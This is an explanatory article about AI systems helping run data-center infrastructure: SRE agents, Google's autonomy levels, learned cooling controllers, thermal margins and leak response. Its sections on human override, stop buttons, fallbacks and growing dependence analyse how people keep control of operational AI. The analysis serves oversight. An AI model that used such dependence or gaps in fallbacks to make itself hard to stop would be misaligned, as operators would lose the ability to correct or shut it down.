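# AI systems operating and designing their own compute infrastructure

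## What keeps an AI system running, and what it means to hand that over

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. It produces nothing until computers load the file and run a user's request through it, and those computers need chips, electricity, cooling and people to repair them. Companies have begun to hand parts of that work to AI. Software trained on data adjusts cooling equipment in data centers and machines in chip factories, and arranges the circuit blocks on new chips. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now diagnose faults in the software that keeps online services running. "AI running its own infrastructure" is a common but loose description of all this, so this section goes through what a running model depends on, then asks which parts companies have handed to AI and whether staff could take them back.

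### The chain behind a running model

The chain starts with chip design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, and Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A single design takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out, simulate and check a chip before anyone builds it. Cadence, Synopsys and Arm hold more than 60% of the market for that software.

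Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. For AI chips, that nearly always means the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose leadership claimed in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. TSMC needs lithography machines to print the circuit patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the kind that the newest chips require. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in the final package.

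The chips then go into a data center. The largest operators are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave rent out only AI computing. The main difficulty is heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 AI processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, and chillers (in effect, very large refrigerators) move it outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators for emergencies. The plans for one site in Project Rainier, a group of data centers for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators. Facilities staff run this equipment, which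 includes deciding how cold the water should be and how many chillers to switch on, and taking pumps out of service for repair.

The hardware runs the software that handles users' requests. Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models online, traced the path of one request in the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* The request first reaches servers at the edge of the network, then front-end machines that check the user's quota and decide whether to admit it, and finally machines with AI chips, which do the arithmetic and produce the reply piece by piece. Any of these can break, and the people who respond practise site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google founded over twenty years ago. Google Cloud describes four stages that an SRE incident usually goes through: an alert pages the engineer on call, the engineer stops the harm to users, the team looks for the underlying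 bug, and someone writes up what happened. Engineers call the second stage mitigation, and it often comes before anyone knows the cause.

The links in this chain fail at very different speeds. If every fab closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centers would go on working. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip was still in use for frontier models (the most capable of their day) 3.9 years after its release. A rack that loses its coolant can run for minutes at best, and a bad software release can start to fail requests within seconds. So people would have years to respond to a fab shutdown but almost no time to respond to a coolant loss or a bad release.

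### Fixed rules, learned controllers and agents

Machines did much of this work long before anyone applied AI to it. Fixed automation follows rules that an engineer wrote down. One example is the PID controller, the standard controller in industry. In a chilled-water loop, it measures the water temperature, compares it with the setpoint (the target a person has chosen) and moves a valve according to the size of the error, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers can read the rule, and the same readings always produce the same response. But a PID controller corrects an error only after it appears, and it controls its own loop without accounting for the rest of the building.

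A learned controller uses a model fitted to data instead of a written rule. For cooling, it uses past sensor readings to predict the temperatures and power use that different combinations of settings would produce, then picks a combination that saves energy within set limits. Google has used such controllers in some of its data centers. Engineers have no written rule to inspect, and the predictions are less reliable when current conditions differ from those in the data.

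A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. It runs a query, reads the result and chooses the next query until it has finished the task. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an example from the company's system for testing and releasing code. One evening, a colleague told the engineer on call that about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. The engineer asked Claude, which traced the fault to a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, that someone had turned on that morning. Claude reported that reverting it was safe, the colleague reverted it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Agents are attractive because nobody has to write a rule for a fault like this in advance, but they are less predictable. In *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser concede that Google's own AI-based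 systems are not always deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions.

In practice companies layer these. Anthropic's alerts fire on fixed rules, and the decision to wake an engineer depends partly on rules and partly on the agent's judgement. In *AI in SRE*, a longer white paper with the same short title, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that an agent at Google cannot directly move traffic away from a group of machines. It sends the request to a separate control layer, where ordinary code checks that enough capacity remains elsewhere. Malesevic and Heiser add that Google need not replace older automation that already does a job well. A company that has added AI on top of working fixed rules may therefore still have those rules to return to if it takes work back from the AI.

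### Whose infrastructure?

The AI that runs a piece of infrastructure is usually not the model hosted on it. A cooling controller is a small predictive model that does not serve users, and the program that arranges blocks on a chip will not run as a service on the finished chip. The phrase "its own infrastructure" therefore applies to AI as a class much more often than to any one system.

Exceptions, where a model helps run infrastructure it also depends on, have become more common with language models. Google's reliability engineers use agents built on Gemini, the company's main model family, and on versions of it fine-tuned on internal data, and Gemini is also one of Google's products. The closest example of a model maintaining itself is in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which calls that coding model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Read closely,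 much of this was earlier versions helping staff train and release later ones. The post comes closer to describing self-maintenance when it says that, during the launch, the model was helping engineers by scaling the clusters of chips up and down as traffic surged. OpenAI published no figures for this and did not explain who approved the changes, so the claim shows only that the company used the model this way.

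When an AI system does help run the infrastructure it depends on, an outage can also disable the tool used for repairs. Palcuie turns to Claude before his monitoring dashboards when something breaks, but according to his speaker's biography, he has to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down. A Gemini outage could also disable Google's agents, unless they run on a separate copy.

### Google's levels of autonomy

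Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how much of incident response an AI has taken over by splitting the job into five functions and marking each as done by a person or by software.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Mitigate | Actuate | Self-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
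| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Monitoring means watching the system and raising alerts. Investigating means working out what is wrong. The heading "Mitigate" is slightly misleading, because the text calls this step approval: someone or something decides that a proposed action should go ahead. Actuating means carrying the action out, for instance by moving traffic or undoing a release. Self-directing means planning a series of actions, watching what each one does, changing course if one fails and staying with the incident until the service is stable. The text describes L0 as entirely human-driven, but the table assigns monitoring to automation even at that level, since alerts fire automatically in any modern service.

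Between L1 and L2, the machine takes over carrying out the work, but a person still makes the decisions. An engineer at L2 may only have to accept or refuse a plan that the agent has prepared, which is a real check if the engineer has time to think about it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a flood of machine-written code changes tires human reviewers and leads to rubber-stamping, and approvals during an outage seem open to the same problem. L3 removes the engineer's approval for a defined set of situations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat the move to L3 as the critical step, which demands much stronger evidence of the agent's precision than the move to L2.

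A level applies to one kind of action at a given moment, so one system can be at two levels at once. AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to production alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The control layer can also lower a single request from L3 to L2 if the risk looks high, and a person must then approve the request. Later sections use this scale for each case, but Google built it for software incidents, so it fits the cooling and chip design cases less closely.

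The table has no column for what happens when the automation fails. Palcuie points out that the best-known scale of this kind, which automotive engineers published in 2014 for self-driving cars, has a column for who takes over when something unexpected happens on the road. His own adaptation for production engineering drops that column and has columns for detection, initial response, prevention and the range of systems covered. Both software scales therefore grade a system only on what it does when the automation works, and a service could reach L3 or L4 with no person or system ready to replace it.

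### What counts as an override

Override here means that a person stops or replaces an automated decision and keeps the service running afterwards. The second half of that definition is the demanding one. Four conditions have to hold:

- Staff notice that something is wrong.
- They have the access to act, meaning the permissions, the controls and a route to them that still works during the failure.
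- They have time to act before the damage is done.
- They have a fallback: rules, equipment or other people that can take over the work once the AI is off.

This is a working test for comparing cases, and no standards body has adopted it. It resembles the conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which argues that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes causal power as the ability to intervene in ways that influence the AI's processes and outputs, and epistemic access as knowing enough about the system to understand what an intervention will do. In the working test, access to act closely matches causal power, and noticing is part of epistemic access. The other two conditions concern the person's state, and the working test assumes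 a willing and alert operator. It can therefore overrate a team whose engineer was paged at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30, the kind of night Palcuie remembers from earlier in his career.

The four conditions from the literature concern influence over the AI, so a person could meet all of them and still have no means of running the service. European law has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, lists the power to disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button that halts it in a safe state. Halting software that screens job applications is safe enough because the applications can wait, but halting a controller that cools a hall of 100-kilowatt racks is safe only if something else is already controlling the temperature.

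Google's arrangements show how an operator can have a stop button for its AI agents but no fallback. The control layer between Google's agents and its production systems has a "Red Button" that lets staff pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission across the whole fleet. If the agents started to drain traffic from healthy machines during a large outage, and an engineer saw it on the dashboard and pressed the button within a minute, the first three conditions would be met.

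Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google must adopt more autonomous mitigation to hold operations costs steady while the pace of software development rises by a projected factor of four. As an illustration, if incidents rose fourfold too, a team that once handled 100 a week would face 400, and under this plan agents would handle the additional 300. Shutting off the agents would leave those 300 incidents to a staff sized for 100, some of whom might never have done the mitigation steps by hand. The same white paper calls it counterproductive to artificially preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills."

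Google's engineers have an argument for that position. If there is more work than any team a company could hire can do by hand, practising the manual method prepares staff for conditions that no longer exist, and the effort is better spent on improving guardrails. Withdrawing L3 permission is also less drastic than switching the agents off, because they can keep investigating while people approve each action. But if manual work cannot scale, the fallback has to be something else, most likely a simpler automated system that someone maintains and tests. Malesevic, who worked on both documents, and Heiser do require that agents have well-defined backup options, automated or manual, and that continuity plans allow for the AI failing. Tests of real overrides can provide evidence of whether such a requirement holds up when staff need it.

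The example describes dependence in two directions. AI depends on people at every stage, from making the chips to responding when equipment fails. While the dependence runs only that way, staff can easily stop an AI by withdrawing its permissions or its power, and they lose only what it was adding. Once the plant also depends on the AI, stopping it is harder, because doing so also shuts down whatever the AI was running, and staff must weigh a certain outage against a suspected fault. This is true even if the AI does not resist being stopped and aims only to lower the electricity bill.

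A company can come to depend on an AI system to run its infrastructure without deciding to. It lets a team shrink, retires an old control system because nobody has used it for three years, or raises the load to a level that only the new system can handle. In cooling, for example, a data center hardly depends on its learned controller if it can return to its old fixed controls and pay somewhat more for electricity. Another data center with the same stop button would depend on its controller completely if its racks were packed so tightly that the old controls could no longer hold the temperature.

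## How learned controllers cool data centers

The electricity a learned controller can save in a data center depends on how the cooling equipment works and how well fixed rules already run it.

### The chiller plant and its rules

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical chiller plant as two loops of water. Cold water flows into the building, absorbs heat and comes back warm. A chiller cools it again by moving the heat into a second loop of condenser water, which runs to an outdoor cooling tower. There some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. In cold weather some plants can switch off the chiller's compressor and use outside air to cool the water instead, which engineers call free cooling.

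Feedback controllers hold each machine to its setpoints, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. A program of fixed rules, the Sequence of Operations, decides which machines run and at which setpoints. Engineers write it from experience and basic physics. It is hard to write well because the machines affect one another. Colder condenser water, for instance, takes more power at the towers but lets the chillers run more efficiently. In data that Luo and colleagues plotted, two chillers used more electricity than one when the building gave off about 700 kilowatts of heat, but less when it gave off about 2,800 kilowatts. The best combination also changes with the weather and with the scale and dirt that build up in the heat exchangers.

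In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) tried to improve on the PID controllers that managed cooling in a large data center. They report that each air handler (a unit that blows air over pipes of cold water and into the server aisles) had its own controller, which staff tuned by hand. Because the controllers worked independently, some air handlers could do little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. Supervisory software rebalanced the load between them.

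### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of a facility's overhead, is the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Suppose the computing equipment draws 100 MW, cooling draws 8 MW and everything else draws 4 MW. The PUE is 112 / 100, or 1.12. If a controller cuts cooling electricity by 30%, to 5.6 MW, the total falls to 109.6 MW and the PUE to 1.096. The site saves 2.4 MW, about 2% of its total use.

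The same 30% cut in cooling energy would save a much larger share of electricity at an ordinary data center. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) puts the global average PUE at 1.55 to 1.59 since 2020 and cooling's share of data center electricity at 30 to 40%. Cooling cannot reach 40% at an average site, because at a PUE of 1.57 everything except computing uses only 36% of the electricity. But if cooling uses 30%, cutting it by 30% saves 9% of the site's electricity, roughly four times the share saved at the efficient site above.

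PUE can also improve while a site uses more electricity, because fans inside the servers count as computing equipment. This could happen if a controller slowed the air handlers until the servers' own fans had to speed up. Lazic and colleagues guard against this by holding the difference in air pressure between the cold and hot aisles at a level that pushes air through the servers.

### Google's path to direct control

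Google began in 2014 by training a neural network on sensor data to predict PUE, so that staff could test a change in the model before making it in the plant. In their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) describe such neural predictors as accurate enough to guide the choice of setpoints.

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind added a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and carried out. Google reported about 40% less cooling energy. Jadhav and Liu write that Lazic and colleagues later criticised that claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. But when Lazic and colleagues, who also worked at Google, introduce DeepMind's work, they credit it with showing that a data center can improve its PUE by adjusting the water temperatures in its cooling plant, and they call their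 own project complementary. The criticism is reasonable, since the 40% is Google's own figure, but that passage doesn't support attributing the criticism to Lazic and colleagues.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the recommendations taught operators some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. In 2018 the company announced that its software was controlling the cooling equipment directly in several data centers.

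The software repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperatures.
3. It discards combinations that break the operators' limits, and those whose predicted results are too uncertain.
4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
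5. The local control system in the data center checks that choice against its own limits and then applies it.

The decision in steps 2 to 4 is an optimisation problem:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a} \hat{E}(s_t, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{c}_j(s_t, a) \le u_j \ \text{for every limit } j$$

Here $s_t$ is the current set of sensor readings, $a$ is a combination of settings, $\hat{E}$ is the predicted energy use, and each $\hat{c}_j$ is a predicted quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay below its limit $u_j$. The software checks the limits against predictions, so settings that pass can still break a limit in the building. Google therefore keeps the local checks, and operators can return to the fixed rules at any time.

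Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. They compare the plant with its own performance before AI control, not with a similar plant running on rules over the same months, and do not explain whether Google adjusted for differences in weather or load. Their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure for a system they describe as only months old, which makes the early part of the curve hard to interpret. It is also unclear whether the baseline period includes the 2016 recommendations, so readers cannot add the 30% to the earlier 40% or rank the two.

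Some evidence besides the headline figure suggests the improvement was real. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, said the software had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Google had also restricted the software to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

### Planning ahead on the server floor

Lazic and colleagues controlled the air handlers rather than the chiller plant. They used model predictive control, the main alternative to Google's neural networks. A model forecasts how the floor would respond to a planned series of actions, and software searches for the series with the lowest cost. The equipment carries out only the first action, and then the software plans again from fresh readings. Replanning makes a rough model usable because the model's errors have little time to build up.

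Their model is a linear equation:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k u_{t-k} + C d_{t-1}$$

The vector $x$ holds temperatures and air pressures around the floor, and $u$ holds the fan speed and valve position of every air handler. The vector $d$ holds what the controller cannot change, mainly the servers' power draw and the temperature of the arriving water. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model's five-step history covers two and a half minutes. The matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ are estimated from data. The team reduced the amount of data needed by assuming each sensor responds only to nearby equipment.

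The software then looks for the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{\tau} \Big[ \sum_{s} q_s (x^s_\tau - x^s_{\text{target}})^2 + \sum_{c} r_c (u^c_\tau - u^c_{\min})^2 \Big]$$

over the planning period, added up across all the air handlers. The first part penalises temperatures and pressures that miss their setpoints. The second penalises running fans faster or opening valves wider than the minimum. The weights $q_s$ and $r_c$ set the balance between them. Hard limits also apply to each setting and to how far it can move in one step, since abrupt changes wear out the hardware.

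To test what data the model needs, the team trained three versions and let each control the floor's cooling for about a day. The first learned from three hours in which fan speeds and valve positions varied at random within a safe range. The second learned from a week of PID logs, 56 times as much data. The third learned from three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it currently estimated to be best. Under comparable conditions, the average cost of fan power and water, in the team's own units, was 110.2 for the version trained on random exploration, 117.9 for the one trained on logs and 140.4 for the one trained on estimated best actions. The logs helped less than their size suggests because the PID controllers had kept the floor so steady that the data barely showed the effect of changing a setting.

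For this work, Jadhav and Liu cite a 17.9% reduction in the cost of running the air handlers, not the whole cooling plant. Configuring a new floor took a few hours of exploration, while existing methods typically took weeks.

### Is it reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system through trial and error, using a numerical reward. Lazic and colleagues call their controller an application of RL, though its planning step is ordinary predictive control. Whether Google's own system uses RL is also disputed. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as confirmed RL unless a public primary source shows an RL controller rather than predictive control. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and the cycle they describe is consistent with either method.

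Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that the core RL algorithm in their own tests is "similar to the one used" for Google's data centers. Like predictive control, their algorithm predicts the average power use over a fixed period after an action and picks the action with the best prediction. It is RL because it also retrains every day on the results of its own choices and sometimes takes an action because the outcome is uncertain.

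Exploration matters to plant operators because a controller that explores will occasionally choose a setting it does not expect to be the best, in order to learn from the result. Gamble and Gao write that Google's software eliminates low-confidence actions, which suggests that it did little or no exploring of that kind in 2018.

### Tests in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues ran the most carefully designed of the field tests, though not in a data center. With Trane, which supplies building control systems, they had their software run the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These buildings were harder to control than a Google data center because the software had to coordinate several chillers and demand changed with the number of people inside.

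Every five minutes the software sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. A group of neural networks, each trained from a different random start, predicted energy use and 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperatures. Disagreement among the networks served as a measure of uncertainty. The software kept an action only if

$$\mu_c + \alpha \sigma_c \le u$$

for every limited quantity, where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma_c$ is the spread of their predictions, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Among the remaining actions it normally chose the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha \sigma_E$, the same sum for energy. When exploring, it favoured low values of $\mu_E - \alpha \sigma_E$ instead, so uncertainty counted in an action's favour.

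At each site, the software and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days for about three months. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, because the previous controller's effects lingered, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The software used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the rules did. The rules were a stronger baseline than usual because the engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings.

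The savings grew over time, but learning may explain only part of the growth, because the team also fixed software during the tests and the weather cooled. Savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the software has few choices when machines are near full capacity. If so, a data center that runs its cooling plant near its limits should save less.

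The old logs caused trouble here as well, because Trane's rules had held many settings constant. Models trained on those logs made almost the same prediction whatever the settings were. The overall prediction error did not reveal this problem, so the team wrote specific tests. One checked whether the predicted change in energy use from moving the chillers' water setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit matched what engineers expected. The team also chose to train the controller on data from its own operation instead of the logs, though this produced only about 300 examples a day.

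Describing the limits took people a surprising amount of work. The final system had 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write every condition as a formula. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so the team had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

### Learning only from the logs

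Operators of a working data center may not let software experiment on their equipment. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the need to experiment by learning only from a fixed record of past operation. Because that record contains no examples of most possible actions, the software can overrate an action that nobody has tried. The error then spreads, because the software's estimate for one moment depends on its estimate for the next.

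Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to compensate for limited logs with knowledge of the room's layout and physics. Their model is a network that connects each temperature sensor to neighbouring sensors and to the air-cooling units that affect it. The model predicts changes both forwards and backwards in time, and training penalises disagreement between the two predictions. Zhan and colleagues justify this by the symmetry of physical laws under time reversal. Heat does not flow from a cool room into a hot server, so the rule is perhaps easier to accept as a check on the model's consistency than as a physical law.

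The reward combines energy and safety. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power grows with the cube of speed, so a fan at 80% speed uses about half the power of one at full speed. A second penalty is close to zero while a cold aisle is well below its temperature limit and climbs steadily once the aisle is above it. Smaller terms cover the water valves and the temperature of the air leaving each unit. The systems from Google and from Luo and colleagues reject any action predicted to break a limit, whereas this reward penalizes overheating by an amount that depends on the weights.

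Zhan and colleagues tested the controller in a large commercial data center for a total of 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, in a mix of short and long runs. They report that the cooling system used 14 to 21% less energy and that no safety or operating limit was violated. Twelve weeks cannot cover every season, and the team measured its own system. But the result comes from a production facility rather than a simulator, and the controller learned without live experiments, which Lazic's and Luo's difficulties with old logs would have suggested was unlikely to work. The team built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare the controller with other methods, since the production site could not tolerate violations.

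Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, test candidate controllers on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the cooling system continually updated with live data. Experts then verify the choice. On a real data center cooling system, this saved up to 4.09% compared with conventional control. They say the use of deep RL in production-scale data centers is still in its early stages, and cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trust AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

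### Why the percentages do not line up

Each percentage depends on what the old controls were like, so ranking these results from Google's 30% down to DCVerse's 4% would be misleading. Two studies of Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, show how much the old controls matter. Both use operating data from 2023, and neither changed anything on the real machine.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, fitted a model to Frontier's own behaviour and found that the plant used about 85 MWh more over the year than the model predicted. Frontier's supporting equipment draws 0.5 to 1.1 MW, so even at the low end the excess is under 2% of its annual use. In the digital-twin paper, Jadhav and Liu instead estimated the least pumping that would keep the machine safe. The plant was running at 2.9 times the minimum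 safe flow, and the estimated saving was 27.8% even after they limited how fast the pumps and temperatures could change.

The first comparison assumes that the plant's normal operation was correct, but the second shows that it was wasteful, because the pumps ran at roughly one fixed speed all winter and a higher one all summer. The second calculation also used only a physical model and a standard optimisation method, without reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement that companies credit to AI may therefore be available from any careful review of old settings, although a learned controller can keep adjusting as conditions change.

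Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed, 18 tested their method only in simulation and five reached physical hardware or a production facility. Reported savings overlapped so much between families of methods that the reviewers could not rank them. One person classified each study from its abstract, so the counts may be slightly off. Ullah and colleagues also note that none of the 28 studies counted water use, an important omission for plants that cool by evaporation.

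### Racks that heat up within seconds

Learned controllers have so far mostly saved electricity in rooms whose heat changes slowly. Lazic and colleagues could assume that the servers' power draw would stay constant over each planning period. AI training breaks that assumption, because thousands of chips start and stop heavy work together, and their power can jump from idle to maximum within seconds.

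Liquid cooling is slow to react because the coolant distribution unit, which pumps liquid through the racks, usually runs on PID control and doesn't respond until the coolant has warmed up. Phaidra, which sells AI control software for cooling, puts the delay at three to five minutes. In the meantime, the temperature overshoots its target and the chips may slow down to avoid overheating. Operators usually prevent this by keeping the coolant colder than necessary, which wastes energy.

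In a press release, Phaidra (2026) describes a feed-forward controller that it developed with RL and tested with NVIDIA and CoreWeave. The controller measures the electrical power going into a rack, which rises as soon as the chips start working, and changes the coolant unit's setpoints before the liquid warms up. Phaidra says this cuts the effective delay from minutes to under 10 seconds. It also reports 75 to 80% less temperature overshoot than well-tuned PID controllers during sudden increases in load, so an overshoot of 4 °C would shrink to 0.8 to 1 °C.

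The tests ran on live systems, including an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models. But the figures come from the vendors, and the release does not give the number or length of the runs. The new controller also has both a learned model and a power signal that the PID controllers did not use, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Engineers can give a fixed-rule controller the same signal, for example by raising coolant flow in proportion to rack power. A test against that design would show how much the learning adds.

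Phaidra promotes its controller mainly as a way to add computing capacity, rather than to lower the electricity bill. With steadier temperatures, operators can run warmer water, use their chillers less and give the spare power to the chips. In the earlier example, a site with a fixed 112 MW supply could put about 2 MW of the power saved on cooling into more computing. CoreWeave and Phaidra are extending the controller across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled machines.

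A site that uses the savings this way becomes dependent on the controller, because the overcooled water also compensated for the PID controllers' slow response. Before switching back to PID control, staff would have to lower the water temperature again or reduce the load.

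## Taking cooling back from the controller

When Google let software control its cooling equipment directly in 2018, it also described how staff could take back control. Gamble and Gao listed eight safeguards, most in a single line, so the right-hand column here describes a fault that each one could address.

| Safeguard | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | The model knows too little about a combination of settings to predict its effect, so the software drops it |
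| Two-layer checks | A chosen setting breaks a limit on the operators' list, or one that the site's own control system holds |
| Continuous monitoring | The building breaks a limit although the prediction looked safe |
| Automatic failover | The software has broken a limit, so the plant moves to a neutral state without waiting for a person |
| Smooth transfer | The handover itself would make the settings jump |
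| Constant communication | The link fails between the building and the cloud, where the AI runs |
| Backup rules | The AI is off and something else has to run the plant |
| Human override | An operator notices a problem that the other safeguards missed |

Uncertainty estimates offer little protection against consistent errors. Several models trained on the same uninformative logs, such as those from the commercial buildings described earlier, could agree with one another and all be wrong. The two-layer checks would stop the resulting choice only if it also broke a written limit. Otherwise, the plant relies on monitoring and failover. Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state or report how often any safeguard has acted, so their list is evidence of careful design but doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

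The human override became more important in 2018 because operators stopped checking each setting in advance, a change they had requested. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. On Google's later autonomy scale, the cooling plant went from roughly L1 to roughly L3, skipping L2, where software carries out each action after a person approves it.

### How long staff have

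The eight safeguards give operators access to the controls and a fallback, but an override also takes time. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats a liquid-cooled rack as a single body that gains and loses heat:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\Big(Q - \frac{T - T_a}{R} - \gamma\,\dot{m}\,(T - T_{in})\Big)$$

$T$ is the rack's temperature, $Q$ is the heat from its chips, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the whole assembly (chips, metal and water) by one degree. The second term is heat that leaks into the room, which is at temperature $T_a$. The third is heat that the coolant carries away, and it grows with the flow $\dot{m}$ and with the gap between the rack and the incoming coolant at $T_{in}$. If cooling stops, the third term vanishes. The leak into the room is small for a rack this powerful, which leaves

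$$\frac{dT}{dt} \approx \frac{Q}{C} = \frac{\text{power}}{\text{mass} \times \text{specific heat}}$$

Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled heat and 18 kW of air-cooled heat for its version of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack. Water has a specific heat of about 4,186 joules per kilogram per °C. If liquid cooling stops, and the liquid-cooled parts and their coolant store as much heat as 200 kg of water, they warm by 118,000 / (200 × 4,186), or about 0.14°C a second. If the chips normally run 15°C below their limit, they reach it in about 106 seconds. The 200 kg is an assumption, and with 50 kg they would reach it in about 27 seconds.

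This calculation assumes the heat spreads evenly through all the water, which happens only while the pumps are running. It therefore fits a rack whose pumps still work but whose coolant is no longer passing its heat to the building's water. If the pumps stop, each chip heats only the metal and the still water next to it. A chip that puts 1 kW into half a kilogram of copper warms by about 5 K a second and uses up the same 15 K in three seconds. Vertiv says a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second after the pumps lose power, and Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) also puts the time in seconds. Both companies sell protection against such failures, but the arithmetic gives times of the same order.

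*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the formula to a 5 kW computing module on a satellite. The module warms by 0.4 K a second, which uses up a 25 K margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that hardware must cut the power within a few seconds, because moving the work to other machines takes too long to protect the chips.

Staff have far more time to respond when cooling weakens than when it stops. If a poor setting leaves 5% of the rack's heat unremoved, the 15 K margin lasts at least 35 minutes, and probably longer, because warmer water gives up heat faster. An operator can notice the warming in that time and switch the controller off.

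Some protections therefore have to run automatically on equipment close to the rack: cutting power to overheating chips, starting a spare pump, and returning to local control when the link to the cloud fails. Google's software makes a decision every five minutes, nearly three times the 106-second margin, so it could miss the whole event between two decisions. In an interview with Data Center Dynamics, Berti of the data center operator NTT described keeping one more coolant distribution unit than the load requires. But a spare unit needs electricity too, and Vertiv says most liquid-cooled sites have no dedicated backup power for their cooling. Chips usually survive by shutting themselves down and losing the work in progress, though Vertiv warns that the memory and power regulators around them may lack the same protection.

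### Who responds to a leak

Stopping a leak may mean shutting off the coolant, so the response has to deal with water and heat at once. Separate teams have historically run the computers and the building systems that control power circuits and cooling valves. In November, NVIDIA (2026) described how its Mission Control software connects the two. NVIDIA's integration guide for its GB200 and GB300 racks divides the work as follows.

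| Fault | What software does | What the guide asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leak in one tray (a server or switch unit) | A compute tray's own controller starts a shutdown timer; Mission Control powers off a leaking switch tray | Inspect on site after Mission Control opens a service ticket |
| Leak in one rack | Cuts the rack's power and closes its coolant valves in both directions | No step listed |
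| Leak along a row | Cuts power to every rack in the row and shuts down the row's coolant unit | No step listed |
| Faulty sensor or false alarm | Calls for an inspection | Inspect on site |

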